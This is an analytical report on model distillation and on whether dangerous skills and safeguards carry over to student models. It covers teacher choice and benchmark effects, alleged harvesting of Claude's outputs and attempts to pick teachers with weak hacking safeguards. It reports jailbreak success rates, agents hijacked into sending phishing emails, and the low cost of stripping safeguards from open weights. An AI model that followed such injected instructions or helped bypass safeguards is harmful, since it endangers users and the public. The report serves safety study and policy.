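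DeepSeek also checked whether a model of this size could do as well without a teacher. It put Qwen2.5-32B through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, after which the model scored 47.0% on the AIME and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on the 800,000 examples instead produced scores of 72.6% and 57.2%. DeepSeek had already run the long search that produced R1's way of reasoning, and the students could learn from the resulting text.

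Anyone else may use R1 in the same way. DeepSeek released it under the very permissive MIT licence and invited users to "distill & commercialize freely". It also changed the terms of its paid service to let customers train on the model's answers, a use that the big American providers restrict. The 800,000 examples come to about 4.3 billion tokens. At DeepSeek's launch price of $2.19 per million output tokens, that much text would have cost about $9,400, plus the cost of any attempts the buyer discarded. A developer could also avoid DeepSeek's service by running the weights itself.

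### A weaker model that teaches better

DeepSeek published the student models but not the examples it trained them on, so other groups made their own examples. OpenThoughts, a project run by researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and elsewhere, began with R1's answers to at most 114,000 questions. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers then worked out which examples produce the best students. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, usually changing one step in how the examples were made and training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of them. They then used the choices that worked best to build a set of 1.2 million examples.

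The model trained on that set, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3 across 12 tests. Its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged 24.0, and DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight student averaged 42.9. The comparison with DeepSeek's student isn't quite even, because DeepSeek started from a different Qwen model and used fewer examples. Still, a group that had never trained a frontier model made a small reasoning model that scored much higher than DeepSeek's, and published the training data.

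Instead of R1, the group used QwQ-32B as the teacher, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba with about a twentieth as many weights. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that R1 is the stronger model, ahead by 8% on GPQA Diamond and 23% on questions from India's engineering entrance exam. But models trained on QwQ-32B's answers to mathematics questions averaged 44.2, while those trained on R1's answers to the same kind of questions averaged 41.6. With coding questions, the averages were 44.2 and 42.3. The standard errors were 0.5 or less, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

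A weaker model isn't automatically a better teacher, though. A third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, has only 14 billion weights, and its students' scores averaged about 30. QwQ's advantage was also uneven, since R1's mathematics answers improved a student's coding more than QwQ's did. And the student in these comparisons was a Qwen model, like QwQ, which may have made QwQ's text easier for it to learn from. Even so, the comparison supports Lambert's remark that the strongest model doesn't write the best training text.

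OpenThoughts still used OpenAI's closed models to generate and select questions, though not to write the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini generated questions where the group needed a model to do so, and rated the coding questions for difficulty. GPT-4.1-mini answered the mathematics and science questions, and the group kept the questions that drew the longest answers but left those answers out of the dataset.

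### What students lose and what developers can add

The 32-billion-weight Qwen student reached 91% of R1's AIME score. If every generation kept 91% of its teacher's score and learned from nothing else, a third generation would score about 60%, down from R1's 79.8%. Part of that loss comes from the student's smaller size rather than the copying.

Some skills can also get worse while reasoning improves. DeepSeek compared its students with GPT-4o and Claude rather than with the models they started from, but *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) provides a close substitute for one of those starting models. It describes a family of Llama models that Nvidia trained partly on R1's reasoning, and it compares the smallest with DeepSeek's student of the same size. Nvidia started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, while DeepSeek started from the version without that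 training.

| Percentage correct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek's student | Nvidia's student after fine-tuning | Nvidia's student after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 50.4 | 62.5 | 61.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 25.3 | 49.0 | 53.5 | 54.1 |
| Using software tools | 44.3 | 37.8 | 62.9 | 63.9 |
| Following exact instructions | 81.8 | 73.4 | 69.9 | 79.3 |

DeepSeek's student is worse than Meta's model at using tools and following instructions, but it may never have had those skills to lose. Nvidia's student had them, but its score for following instructions fell by 12 points during fine-tuning. Nvidia recovered most of that by training the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. Tool use improved, probably because Nvidia had included examples of it.

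Factual knowledge is harder to add this way. Training on 1.2 million examples more than doubled OpenThinker3-7B's average score, but it didn't help on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which require a lot of specialist knowledge. OpenThinker3-7B scored 10.2% on those, and its starting model scored 12.7%.

A developer's model can surpass its teacher, but this usually takes extra compute. Nvidia found that fine-tuning brought its largest model, with 253 billion weights, close to R1's level but not above it. It then used about 140,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning in science, which took the model past R1 on GPQA Diamond. Nvidia concludes that distillation alone limits how well a student can perform, and that reinforcement learning can raise that limit.

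### From Kimi to Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco company, followed a similar plan with a Chinese model as one of the teachers. In July 2026 it published Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights that it had pretrained itself on 45 trillion tokens. To start the next stage, it fine-tuned Inkling on text from "open-weights models including Kimi K2.5". *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that Moonshot published that model's weights, earlier the same year, for researchers and developers to build on. Thinking Machines Lab says this fine-tuning took a small fraction of the computing. Most of the computing went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts.

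Training on Kimi's text didn't limit Inkling to Kimi's level. By Thinking Machines' figures, Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, against K2.5's 51.3%. Inkling was slightly ahead on the 2026 AIME and slightly behind on GPQA Diamond, and K2.5 led by four points on Humanity's Last Exam when both could use tools. The company gives no scores for an Inkling trained without Kimi's text, so readers can't tell how much the text helped. Fine-tuning on the text used a small share of the computing, which fits Lambert's view that such fine-tuning only gets a new behaviour started.

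Inkling could also have learned indirectly from Claude. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of harvesting Claude's outputs, and if Moonshot trained K2.5 on them, some of what K2.5 learned might have reached Inkling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the model's licence as Apache 2.0, which lets others build further models from Inkling. The company also suggests using a smaller version, Inkling-Small, to generate training data for other models.

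| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot collects Claude's answers | Alleged | Anthropic reported over 3.4 million exchanges in February 2026 but published no records |
| Moonshot trains K2.5 on those answers | Unknown | Moonshot has not published K2.5's full training data |
| Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights | Documented | *Kimi K2.5* |
| Thinking Machines trains Inkling on K2.5's text | Documented | Thinking Machines Lab's launch announcement |
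| Something learned from Claude survives in Inkling | Unknown | Nobody has published a test of this |
| Another developer trains on Inkling's text | Unknown | The licence permits it |

The timing makes it uncertain whether Moonshot used the answers for K2.5. Anthropic didn't say when it counted the 3.4 million exchanges, so some may have come too late for a model released early in the year. Even if Moonshot did use them, Thinking Machines took only text from K2.5, which anyone can download, mixed it with text from other models, and then trained Inkling at length on the model's own attempts. No one has alleged that Thinking Machines took part in harvesting Claude's answers.

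### Why the trail fades

Another route from a closed model to later training data is better documented, and it didn't require anyone to deliberately collect the closed model's outputs. DeepSeek says that the web pages it used to pretrain V3 contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which V3 may have learned indirectly. It says it didn't include them on purpose. Whether DeepSeek also collected outputs from OpenAI directly is the separate dispute described earlier. Nvidia later used V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 to write a large collection of questions and worked answers, which it published.

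At least two other developers have trained on that collection. One made EngGPT2, and the other made the model described in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), which drew about 6.7% of its training mix from the collection. Both developers call their models "sovereign", although Chinese models wrote some of the training text and may have learned from American ones. Each step is documented, but nobody knows how much of what V3 learned from OpenAI's answers reached these two models.

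Published datasets like Nvidia's make the second round of copying even easier than open weights do, because a developer can train on a teacher model's outputs without running the model. These datasets can also be valuable for training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that when Nvidia added synthetic legal texts to the pretraining of one of its smaller models, the average score on a set of legal tasks rose from 64.6 to 74.7.

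Licence terms can follow a dataset from one developer to the next. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), anyone who distributes a model trained on Nvidia's collection has to meet conditions in the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. OpenAI's ban on training competitors doesn't pass to later developers in the same way, because it is part of a contract with OpenAI's customers, and a developer can download Nvidia's collection without being a customer.

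The more sources a developer mixes, the less sense it makes to speak of a single teacher. Nvidia assembled 33 million examples for Llama-Nemotron. Qwen models wrote some of the science questions, R1 worked through them, and other Llama models supplied answers without reasoning. Some of the chat prompts came from ShareGPT, which was also the source of Vicuna's training conversations.

Ai2's Olmo is easier to trace because the institute publishes its data, but a list of the final training examples still wouldn't show everything the model learned from. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, Ai2 took science examples from OpenThoughts and removed the reasoning traces, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). It also replaced old answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1, another closed model. But Ai2 started this version from the weights of Olmo's reasoning model,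 which it had already trained on examples with the traces left in.

A model can also influence another without contributing any text. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia trained a chat model for its newest Nemotron family using a grader that compared each answer with a fixed answer from Google's open-weight Gemma 4. The chat model was judged against Gemma's answers but never had to reproduce them, so a search for Gemma's phrases in the training examples could miss the connection.

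Official paperwork doesn't necessarily name a model's teachers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), a form for the European market, has a space for naming the models that generated synthetic data. The company wrote only "internal models and third party models" there, and "N/A" under "model dependencies". Inkling's model card also mentions synthetic data without naming its source. A developer who built on Inkling and read only these two documents wouldn't learn that Kimi was involved, although the company disclosed this in its launch announcement.

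Because these records are so sparse, people sometimes ask a model what it is. Some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's text. He may well be right, but a model can also learn to say this from conversations that people posted online, or from an open-weight teacher that had already learned it. A correct answer is no better evidence of what a model was trained on, because developers train their models to give the right name. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples included some on "self-cognition", and Nvidia added "updated model identity" data for Nemotron 3.5.

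A model calling itself Claude is weak evidence that it was trained directly on Claude's answers. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 60% of models trained directly on those answers sometimes call themselves Claude, and so do 30% of models exposed to such text only on the web or through another open model. An investigator who thought the two explanations equally likely, and then saw a model call itself Claude, should put the chance of direct training at 67%. That might justify asking the developer for its training records, but an accusation of direct copying would still have a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

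## Do dangerous abilities and safeguards pass to the copy?

Closed models such as Claude have abilities that their owners withhold from most customers, including writing working attacks on software. A student model trained on a closed model's answers could gain some of that ability, even if the answers are about something else. It could also fail to learn to refuse the requests that the closed model refuses. The evidence on these two possibilities is quite different.

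### Hacking skill from ordinary text

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model "can help achieve dangerous capabilities" in biology or hacking even when the training exchanges contain little about those subjects. It attributes this to general reasoning, which improves performance on nearly every task, including those the harvester didn't ask about. Anthropic didn't say which student model it tested, which tests it used, how many exchanges it trained on or what the scores were. "Can help" could also describe a small gain.

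*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a chemistry test, training an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's permitted answers closed about 40% of the gap to an unrestricted frontier model.

Anthropic's explanation fits the *s1* experiment, which suggested that reasoning traces mostly help a student model use what it learned in pretraining. An open-weight model's pretraining data usually includes a good deal about computer security and science, and better reasoning would help the model apply it. Fine-tuning is much worse at adding specialist facts. Hacking is largely programming, so it should benefit more from general training text than biology does, though this is an inference and nobody has compared the two directly.

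Some test results support the link between programming and hacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, compared an open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) with three closed American models in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The tests included PortBench, a private test of translating programs between programming languages; ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks; and CTF-Archive, a set of security puzzles.

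| Score, % | PortBench | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80.1 | 57.2 | 65.6 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0 | 40.7 | 70.5 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.7 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 90.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7 | 21.4 | 39.3 | 91.4 |

The four models rank in the same order on ExploitBench as on PortBench, which has nothing to do with security. Their scores on the science questions in GPQA Diamond are within 5 points of each other and don't predict hacking skill. Four models are a very small sample, and a developer that works hard on programming may also work hard on security. But if the pattern holds, a developer that collected only programming answers could unintentionally make its model better at hacking.

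Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a possible counterexample, because it is much weaker at hacking than its general scores suggest. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. The best models achieved it for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

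The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is behind. If so, a student model picks up less of its teacher's skill at the hardest security tasks than of its other abilities. But only Moonshot knows how much copying went into K3, and a model trained with no copying and little security training could have got the same scores. K3 also completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so this is weaker evidence about attacks on real companies, but a model can evidently trail the frontier by a wide margin and still be useful to an attacker.

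### Zhipu looks for a hacking teacher

According to Anthropic, Zhipu deliberately set out to copy hacking skill from closed American models. Before releasing GLM-5.3 in August 2026, its researchers turned public collections of software flaws into practice challenges and had the closed models solve them. They tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first, but its safeguards for hacking requests, which are stricter than those of Anthropic's older models, degraded the results so much that Zhipu gave up on it. Zhipu then collected solutions from the top model of another American developer, which Anthropic doesn't name, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose these two models "expressly because" they judged the safeguards weaker.

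This story makes Fable, Anthropic's main product, look good, and Anthropic published no records to support it. But Anthropic also admits in it that Opus 4.6 was easier to use for this purpose, which the company had no commercial reason to disclose.

GLM-5.3 is very good at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found its ability to write attack code more than twice that of its predecessor. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could build complete attacks on its own. They say Mythos Preview was the first model able to do this, five months earlier, and Anthropic limited access to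 Mythos for that reason.

It's unclear how much of this came from copying. Zhipu says it trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise security tasks in controlled environments, and Axios reports that as the reason for its skill. Both accounts could be true, since a set of challenges with checkable answers is useful both for collecting a teacher's solutions and for reinforcement learning. Anthropic doesn't say how many solutions Zhipu collected or compare GLM-5.3 with a version trained without them.

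If Anthropic's account is right, a teacher's safeguards can keep some dangerous text out of a student's training data. But Fable's safeguards worked because Zhipu was asking about hacking. A request to fix an ordinary bug would not trigger them, and Anthropic says that harmless exchanges can also pass on dangerous ability. Zhipu also quickly found a teacher with weaker safeguards, so Fable's safeguards may have changed the source of the solutions more than their quality.

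### Why a student may not learn to refuse

A student model can learn to refuse from examples, but fine-tuning only trains it towards the answers in its training set. A developer collecting solutions to programming problems would probably delete refusals because they don't solve anything. If Claude declined one request in a thousand, a million exchanges would include about 1,000 refusals, and deleting them would leave the student with no examples of its teacher refusing.

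Output distillation can pass safeguards to the copy. A developer that wanted its model to be as cautious as Claude could send Claude harmful requests, save the refusals and add them to the training set.

A student model can also lose safeguards it already had. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless text undid a model's safeguards. A developer that starts with an open-weight model that has safeguards and trains it on a large set of coding answers may therefore have to retrain it to refuse harmful requests.

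Much of a closed model's protection is outside its weights. CAISI distinguishes between model-level safeguards, which training builds into the weights, and system-level safeguards, such as separate programs that check requests and answers. These programs stay on the provider's computers, along with its account checks and monitoring. When a program blocks a request, the harvester gets no useful answer to train on and learns nothing about how the program works.

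The same thing happens when a company publishes weights of its own. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to work on its safeguards. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of that training come with the downloaded weights. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 themselves could add screening and monitoring, but an attacker has no reason to.

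Anthropic's claim that its safeguards "do not transfer" to a distilled model is therefore well supported, at least for the system-level ones. The Frontier Model Forum goes further, saying that distilled models keep strong coding skills but learn "little, if any" of the source model's safety training. That is likely for a typical set of collected outputs, but neither organisation published a measurement. A useful measurement would compare how often the same student model refuses requests before and after training on Claude's text.

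### How often open-weight models refuse

Testers have measured the finished models instead. In the newest results, from September 2026, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, using simple techniques that didn't work on Claude with its safeguards active. Even at the lower rate, three independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so an outside test would be more convincing.

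Two months earlier, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the simulated network. They didn't report a refusal rate.

For its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and gave the model 30 requests with clearly malicious or unauthorised purposes. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. However, it never refused on ten tasks from ExploitBench, although each task gave it up to 300 messages in which to do so. These tasks involve writing a real attack but don't state a malicious purpose, and a security researcher might have good reason to ask for the same thing. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American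 ones.

For *Security Stress Test*, the research organisation FAR.AI gave DeepSeek's V4-Pro harmful requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every direct request, but attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested.

In September 2025, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, published the oldest of these results, which are also among the most quoted. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack agents built on the models, for example by getting them to send phishing emails during an unrelated task. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow the malicious instructions.

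The percentages come from different requests and jailbreaks, so they can't be used to rank the models. They do show a consistent gap between Chinese open-weight models and closed American ones when someone tries to get around the safeguards.

### Is copying to blame?

US agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu of harvesting closed models' outputs, and all three have released models with weak safeguards. The tests provide only limited evidence that copying caused the weakness.

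Part of the gap comes from how the testers set up the comparison. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with the system-level protections the public gets. It added no such protections to the Chinese models, because someone who runs downloaded weights wouldn't have any. This setup fairly reflects what users face, but it would put any open-weight model at a disadvantage, including one that wasn't trained on a closed model's outputs.

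CAISI's 2025 test is a slightly better comparison because one of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also has open weights. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, when testers used public jailbreaks, the American models complied with 5% to 12% of harmful requests and DeepSeek's models complied with 95% to 100%. If the American range includes gpt-oss, an open-weight model can resist jailbreaks about as well as a closed one when its developer trains it to.

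The accused companies' models also differ a great deal from one another. A common jailbreak worked on R1-0528 almost every time, while jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers to malicious requests less detailed. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. The difference probably reflects how much work each developer put into safeguards, because the two models should have been more alike if training on Claude's or GPT's text removed caution from every model. FAR.AI's finding that V4-Pro still had a known weakness from the previous DeepSeek model fits this explanation.

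Copying could still contribute indirectly to weaker safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI built up their safeguards over several years while their models were becoming more capable. A developer that reaches the same level faster by copying has less time to build its own, and training on harvested text doesn't replace that work. The same argument applies equally to a developer that catches up by buying more chips.

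Refusals are also of limited use once someone has the weights. CAISI says people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however well it resists jailbreaks, and it treats its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, estimates that stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Because of this possibility, OpenAI tested a deliberately altered version of gpt-oss before releasing the model.

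Better refusals would still stop people who use the model through a commercial host, or who lack the skill or patience to alter it. Resistance to hijacking protects the model's own users, who don't want to remove it. But even if Zhipu had trained the model to refuse perfectly, it would make little difference to a skilled attacker with a copy of the weights.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model can't be talked into revealing something it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining text. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, they first removed documents about biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A keyword list flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents, and the strictest filter removed them all. In the last stage of training, a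 milder filter used a small second model to pick out harmless flagged documents to keep. This second check added less than 1% to the computation.

The researchers then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a harder version, where the model never saw the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects didn't drop.

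Next, O'Brien and colleagues tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this training well through 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within several hundred steps. Some of these try to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject, and the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* says that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse them.

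That is a large improvement in resistance, but it doesn't make relearning impossible. The 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the original training text. A developer with much more text on the subject could presumably teach it to a filtered model, just as pretraining teaches it to an unfiltered one. Filtering makes this more expensive and means the developer has to find the text.

Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models made good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers gave them one. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, helped prevent this. But none of their defences, alone or combined, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can look up the passage may not gain much from having a model read it. This is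 true of a single fact, but less true of a long project that draws on hundreds of papers.

They also tried teaching false information. They had Claude rewrite the biology documents from the fine-tuning test to include errors, then mixed the results into the last stage of a model's original training. This did little to suppress the knowledge and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess.

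It isn't clear how far these results apply to a model like Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many weights. Hacking material is also harder to remove from training data than biology, because a developer can drop papers on dangerous viruses without making its model worse at most things customers pay for, but can't do the same with programming. The *International AI Safety Report* describes this trade-off between safety and usefulness, and warns that developers can't be sure of finding every harmful document in such large datasets.

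The developer of a model trained on a closed model's outputs would have to apply the filter, because the closed model's owner doesn't control the rest of the training data. The developer would also have to filter the collected outputs, and a topic filter would miss the harmless-looking exchanges that Anthropic says can raise dangerous ability. Those exchanges may matter less if the base model lacks the underlying knowledge, since better reasoning would have less knowledge to draw on. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning their filtered models on harmless text did not increase the models' knowledge of the dangerous biology. But that text came from Wikipedia, and they didn't test the reasoning and programming answers that developers collect from closed models.

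## Can an ability be withdrawn once it is in open weights?

A developer can't recall weights it has published, but it can quickly cut off access to a closed model. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off its two best models for every customer to comply with a US government order. Published weights aren't always a lasting problem, though, because some open-weight models are too big for most people to run, and some abilities lose their value as newer models overtake them.

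### Alpaca's demo

Stanford announced Alpaca, its $600 imitation of an OpenAI model, on 13 March 2023 and closed the public demo eight days later. It blamed hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). The demo had filtered out harmful content with OpenAI's moderation service and marked Alpaca's answers with a hidden statistical watermark so that others could recognise them. Taori and colleagues had acknowledged from the start that people could avoid both measures by training their own model.

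Willison (2023) reported in *Train and run Stanford Alpaca on your own machine* that the hosting company Replicate had done so by 16 March and had published step-by-step instructions. Anyone could follow them by renting one or more A100 GPUs for a few hours. By early April, users had made more than 2,400 copies of Stanford's code on GitHub. The developer of one spin-off, Alpaca-LoRA, said it could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer the size of a credit card.

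Stanford took down its Alpaca demo but didn't try to withdraw the ability itself. It deliberately left the code and the 52,000 training examples online because it thought the recipe was so simple that publishing them added little risk. It probably couldn't have withdrawn them anyway, since GitLink, a Chinese code host, has a copy of the repository from when the demo was still running. OpenAI retired text-davinci-003, the model whose answers Alpaca was trained on, in January 2024, but people can still download those answers.

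### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

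The government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it complied by shutting both models off for everyone worldwide. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the letter arrived, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the later dates.

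| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | Anthropic receives the letter, then shuts off both models; its other models stay available |
| 26 June | Commerce allows a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide |

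The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. They had the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic brought Fable back with a newly trained filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Commerce also kept the right to change the list of approved Mythos users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An open-weight developer can't update every copy of its model or choose who uses it.

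Commerce's legal authority for the order was uncertain. According to Mayer Brown, the department had consistently held that using software remotely was not an export, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand. None of this delayed the shutdown, because Anthropic controlled the service and chose to comply immediately.

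The order had no effect on answers that customers had saved between 9 and 12 June, or on other companies' models. Anthropic tested several less capable models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable and write the same demonstration. Moonshot had published the weights of a coding version of K2.7 on the day of the order. Anthropic wanted its product back, so it had an interest in making Amazon's results look ordinary. Its comparison also covers only those flaws, not everything Fable could do without safeguards. But if Anthropic is right, an attacker who wanted those results could have used K2.7 throughout the 19 days. Organisations that had been using Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own systems lost access to it for at least two weeks.

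### Why nobody can recall the weights

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the open-weight model WizardLM-2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it, and copies were soon all over the internet, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The hosting company OctoAI, which was already offering the larger version when Microsoft withdrew it, kept it available and ran its own toxicity tests, according to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. About two years later, another host, DeepInfra, still listed the smaller version under Microsoft's name on its page *microsoft/WizardLM-2-7B*.

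A withdrawal works only if everybody cooperates. Suppose 100 people download a model before its developer changes its mind, and each has a 95% chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that all of them do so is

0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6%

A single remaining copy can keep the ability available, because it works as well as the original and whoever has it can upload it again. Deleting every copy of a model with millions of downloads, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, isn't realistic.

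A developer can't build in a reliable off switch either. Some commercial programs contact the maker's server to check that the user still has a licence, but a weights file is only a set of numbers and can't contact a server. Other people publish the software that runs it, and anyone can use or change that software. The model can also run on a computer with no internet connection. A developer could train the model to stop answering after a certain date, but users could give it a false date or fine-tune the behaviour away.

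Deleting the original also leaves in place the models that other developers have fine-tuned from it or trained on its answers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models have "no undo button". Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of versions of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### Losing control before there are any weights

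Answers that a customer has saved are as hard to withdraw as weights, and much easier to copy. lordx64's *Qwable v1* describes a small open-weight model trained on 4,659 examples, totaling about 12.2 million tokens, from one developer's programming sessions with Fable 5. At roughly four characters per token, the examples take up about 50 megabytes, or one thirty-thousandth the size of Kimi K3's weights. Another Hugging Face account has since uploaded a copy of lordx64's model, so deleting the original would no longer remove the model from the site.

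There is no good evidence that Qwable gained much of Fable's ability. Its developer had published no formal tests, and one person's programming sessions are a narrow sample. The model had already been trained on text from an older Claude model, so even a good score might have little to do with Fable.

Saved text can become more useful with time, though, because people can train newer base models on it. The developer TeichAI later trained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on public records of Fable's work and a much larger private collection. *Qwen3.8 27B Fable Distill GGUF* reports gains on three benchmarks, from 0.591 to 0.637, from 0.782 to 0.832 and from 0.896 to 0.911. The gains are modest and don't show that the student is close to Fable. But Anthropic can't delete the private collection, and TeichAI can train the next Qwen model on it too.

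A closed developer can still stop a collection from growing by cutting off access at this stage. This may matter a great deal if the harvester has only a few thousand examples.

### Who can run Kimi K3?

Kimi K3's weights are public, but most people don't have a computer that can run the model. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion for each token. It is divided into 896 small networks called experts and uses 16 of them for each token. Those 16 change from one token to the next, so the computer has to keep all the experts ready.

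Moonshot stores most of the weights at 4 bits each. At that size, 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, and parts stored at higher precision bring the download to 1.56 terabytes. A Hugging Face user concluded from the deployment instructions that eight B300 GPUs were the practical minimum among Nvidia's chips. In *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3*, another user suggested 21 older H100s or, as the cheapest option, 16 Nvidia DGX Spark desktop computers.

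| Model | Equipment | Total memory |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 1.56 TB | 8 B300 GPUs | 2.3 TB |
| Kimi K3, 1.56 TB | 21 H100 GPUs | 1.7 TB |
| Kimi K3, 1.56 TB | 16 DGX Spark computers | 2.0 TB |
| Qwable, compressed to 18 GB | 1 gaming graphics card | 24 GB |

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimated that the equipment to run K3 would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, AsiaOne reports. Sixteen Sparks would have cost about $64,000 at their 2025 launch price of $3,999 each, excluding network equipment, but they would run K3 slowly. Either cost would deter most individuals, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

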